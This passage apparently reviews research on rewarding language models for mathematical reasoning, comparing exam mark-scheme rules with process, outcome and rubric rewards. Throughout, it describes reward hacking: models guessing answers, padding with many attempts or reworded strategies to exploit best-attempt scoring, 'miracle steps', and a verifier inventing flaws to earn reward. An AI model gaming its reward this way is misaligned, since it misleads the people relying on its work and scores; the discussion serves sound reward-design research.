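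The rule against bare answers is another protection, although Qualifications Scotland made several exceptions to it in its 2026 paper. Students who write only 2(x + 5)² − 47 when asked to complete the square get two marks out of three. In a vector question, the correct coordinates without working earn both marks, but the same numbers written as a column vector earn one.

A reward for final answers has no such rule. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that its absence may encourage models to guess an answer and check it, since guessing always gets at least as much reward as giving up. The paper does not test this conjecture with an experiment.

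Guessing and checking is sometimes a complete method. One sample student in the Scottish instructions writes 2(x + 5)² − 47 immediately, then expands it to get the original expression, and earns all three marks. The expansion proves that the two expressions are equal, so it doesn't matter how the student found the answer. But if a question asks for every solution, checking one guess doesn't show that there are no others. A rule that requires whatever working establishes the answer to each question would therefore be better than a ban on guessing.

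### Several attempts at one problem

Students sometimes leave more than one attempt on the page. Under the Scottish rule, if they use the same strategy each time and don't identify a final answer, the marker gives them the lowest mark. If they try different valid strategies, the marker finds the lowest mark for each strategy and awards the highest of these:

$$\text{mark}=\max_{\text{strategies}}\ \min_{\text{attempts}}\ (\text{mark for the attempt})$$

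In the official example, two attempts at one strategy are worth 3 and 4 marks, and two attempts at another are worth 1 and 5. The student gets 3, although one attempt was worth 5.

Scoring a model on its best attempt would encourage it to write as many as possible. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of full marks, a model that wrote ten would have an 89% chance of getting full marks. Under the Scottish rule, ten attempts using the same strategy would earn full marks only if all ten were right, which would almost never happen.

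The rule offers less protection against a model that uses ten different strategies, because the highest mark counts and the chance is 89% again. Students rarely have time to exploit this, but a model can write thousands of words per problem. It could also reword the same approach, which the marker might count as new. A developer would need to limit the number of strategies or require the model to choose one.

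The rule's main drawback is that it would discourage useful exploration. A model might make a slip, start the same method again and get it right. If it doesn't say which version is final, it gets the lower mark, so the successful second attempt adds nothing to its mark. On a hard problem, the fourth attempt at one idea may be the first that works, so the developer wants the model to persist.

Students can avoid the penalty by identifying their final answer or by crossing out the old working and replacing it. A model could do the same with an explicit retraction, such as "the previous two lines are wrong". But models often abandon an approach without saying so, and the marker would have to guess whether they had. Gan and colleagues' PRM instead estimates whether each step repairs an earlier error. Using it as a reward raised accuracy by an average of 2.1% over a standard PRM.

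A simpler arrangement would let the model explore freely and then write a clean solution, and would apply the Scottish rule only to that solution. The model could try one idea four times without a penalty, but it couldn't submit four answers and claim credit for the best. Because exploration would earn credit only through the solution it produced, the arrangement would give little guidance on problems the model never comes close to solving.

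### Training on mark-scheme scores

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on something close to a mark scheme for each problem. They had noticed that models trained on final answers often reached them through "miracle steps", sudden jumps to a correct result with no valid derivation. In one example, a model has to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it tries the correct pair, checks it only for n = 1, and declares it the only solution.

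The model may make some of these jumps because it has memorised the answer. The researchers asked it for answers without any working and looked at its 64 most likely replies. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which it had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The model may have seen these answers in its original training data, though the experiment can't prove it.

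Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria that any valid method could meet. A smaller model learned to use the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10. This score replaced the answer check as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model. Because the score covers the whole solution instead of adding up step scores, extra steps don't automatically raise it.

Mang and colleagues compared this with training on final answers. They let each model try every problem from the 2024 AIME, a hard US competition, up to 1,024 times, and measured how often at least one attempt had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The figure was 26.7% with answer rewards and 62.6% with rubric rewards. Across all their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 with answer rewards to 50 with rubric rewards.

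Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the example scores and judged whether the final reasoning was sound, so the model may partly have learned to write what Gemini rates highly. The researchers compared Gemini's judgements with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards their own method. When only final answers are counted, which doesn't require Gemini, the same AIME figure still rose from about 58% to 84%.

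Of the correct answers that the scoring model gave full marks, 17.6% had unsound reasoning. The scoring model also stayed fixed during training, and the researchers warn that it may undervalue new but valid methods as the model being trained improves.

#### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof may have no final answer to check, so the reward has to come entirely from the mark. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used three marks: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Experts marked a sample of AI-written proofs, and a verifier model learned to reproduce their marks.

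A verifier rewarded only for the right mark could correctly give a flawed proof 0.5, invent the flaws it reported, and still earn the reward. The researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its score. By that model's own scores, the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks were no less accurate. An exam board has a similar reason to ask how a trainee marker reached a mark as well as whether it was right.

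The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where the second term depends on whether its own mark matches the verifier's and whether the faults it reports are real. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if the model calls it perfect. A sound proof that the model correctly calls sound earns 1. Admitting a fault is therefore better than hiding it, but fixing it is better still.

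With a lot of computation for searching and revising, the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs. Shao and colleagues don't compare their reward with an alternative under the same conditions, so the results show that a three-level mark can support very strong performance, but not how much the mark contributed.

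### Process and outcome rewards compared

Where a program can check the answer, process rewards have often added little. Gao and colleagues found a gain of less than one point over answer checks, and Cheng and colleagues found a gain of one point with their PRM on its own. Cheng and colleagues also note that the team behind DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model trained mainly on checked answers, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

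Some results from 2026 are more favourable. *PRIME* (2026) compared a reward for the right answer with one that also required consistent reasoning, as judged by a large language model. The added requirement raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. On the 2024 AIME, both models gained more than eight points. Because this reward still requires the right answer, a model can't gain reward from plausible steps that lead to a wrong one.

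The largest gain is in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, which trained a model with only half a billion parameters on primary-school word problems. Accuracy was 63.7% with process rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone. The process reward credited each step that matched a calculation in the reference solution. The last of those calculations normally gives the answer, so the process reward probably included much of the outcome reward.

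The abstract reports that process rewards also made the reasoning more valid, but the detailed results show that process rewards alone made it less valid. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of solutions were logically well formed after training with process rewards alone, compared with 40% under outcome rewards and 56% before training. The solutions trained on process rewards alone also differed most from the reference length. A mixture weighted 90% on process and 10% on outcome produced the best reasoning, with 60% validity and 61.1% accuracy. Reversing the weights gave 49.3% accuracy, lower than either reward alone. The paper suggests that the two signals conflicted, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the low accuracy.

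One likely reason for these differences is how often the model already succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by training models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 updates, then learned to produce it reliably. Another model that started at about 0.5% never learned to produce it reliably.

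Clay and colleagues also used one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. They gave partial credit for five parts of the solution, much as a mark scheme might credit factorising the expression as (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), counting the 67 and 51 pairs that make each factor zero, and subtracting the one pair they share to get 117. Answer rewards again failed when the model almost never reached 117. The researchers conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. They caution that they could make the reward so accurate because they had only one problem to mark.

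The case for process rewards is therefore strongest for proofs and for problems slightly too hard for a model. Elsewhere, checking only the final answer may provide most of the benefit, and may even improve the marking of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to judge solutions and rewarded it only for correctly predicting whether the final answer was right. The model also got better at checking individual steps, without step labels.

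### What marking teaches people and models to write

Students also adapt to the way teachers mark them. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2004 that physics instructors said they valued reasoning but graded in ways that discouraged students from showing it. A student who writes out every step gives the marker more chances to find mistakes, while one who writes very little may get the benefit of the doubt. The Scottish logarithm question shows the same problem on a small scale, because Candidate F would have scored higher by leaving out the false first line.

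Rubric rewards also changed what Mang and colleagues' model wrote, but in a more welcome way. Its solutions became longer and more complete, though harmless mistakes in otherwise correct solutions rose from 67 to 118. The researchers think writing out more steps gave the model more chances to slip. A reward that deducted heavily for every visible slip could have taught it to write less. Exam boards avoid this problem by taking away only the mark that the slip affects, and a developer could do the same.

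Rewarding visible reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but rewarding only the answer doesn't guarantee a faithful record either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer and whether a reader could use it to check that answer. On tasks where both measures were still low after training that rewarded only the answer, models trained without written reasoning improved about as much as those trained with it.
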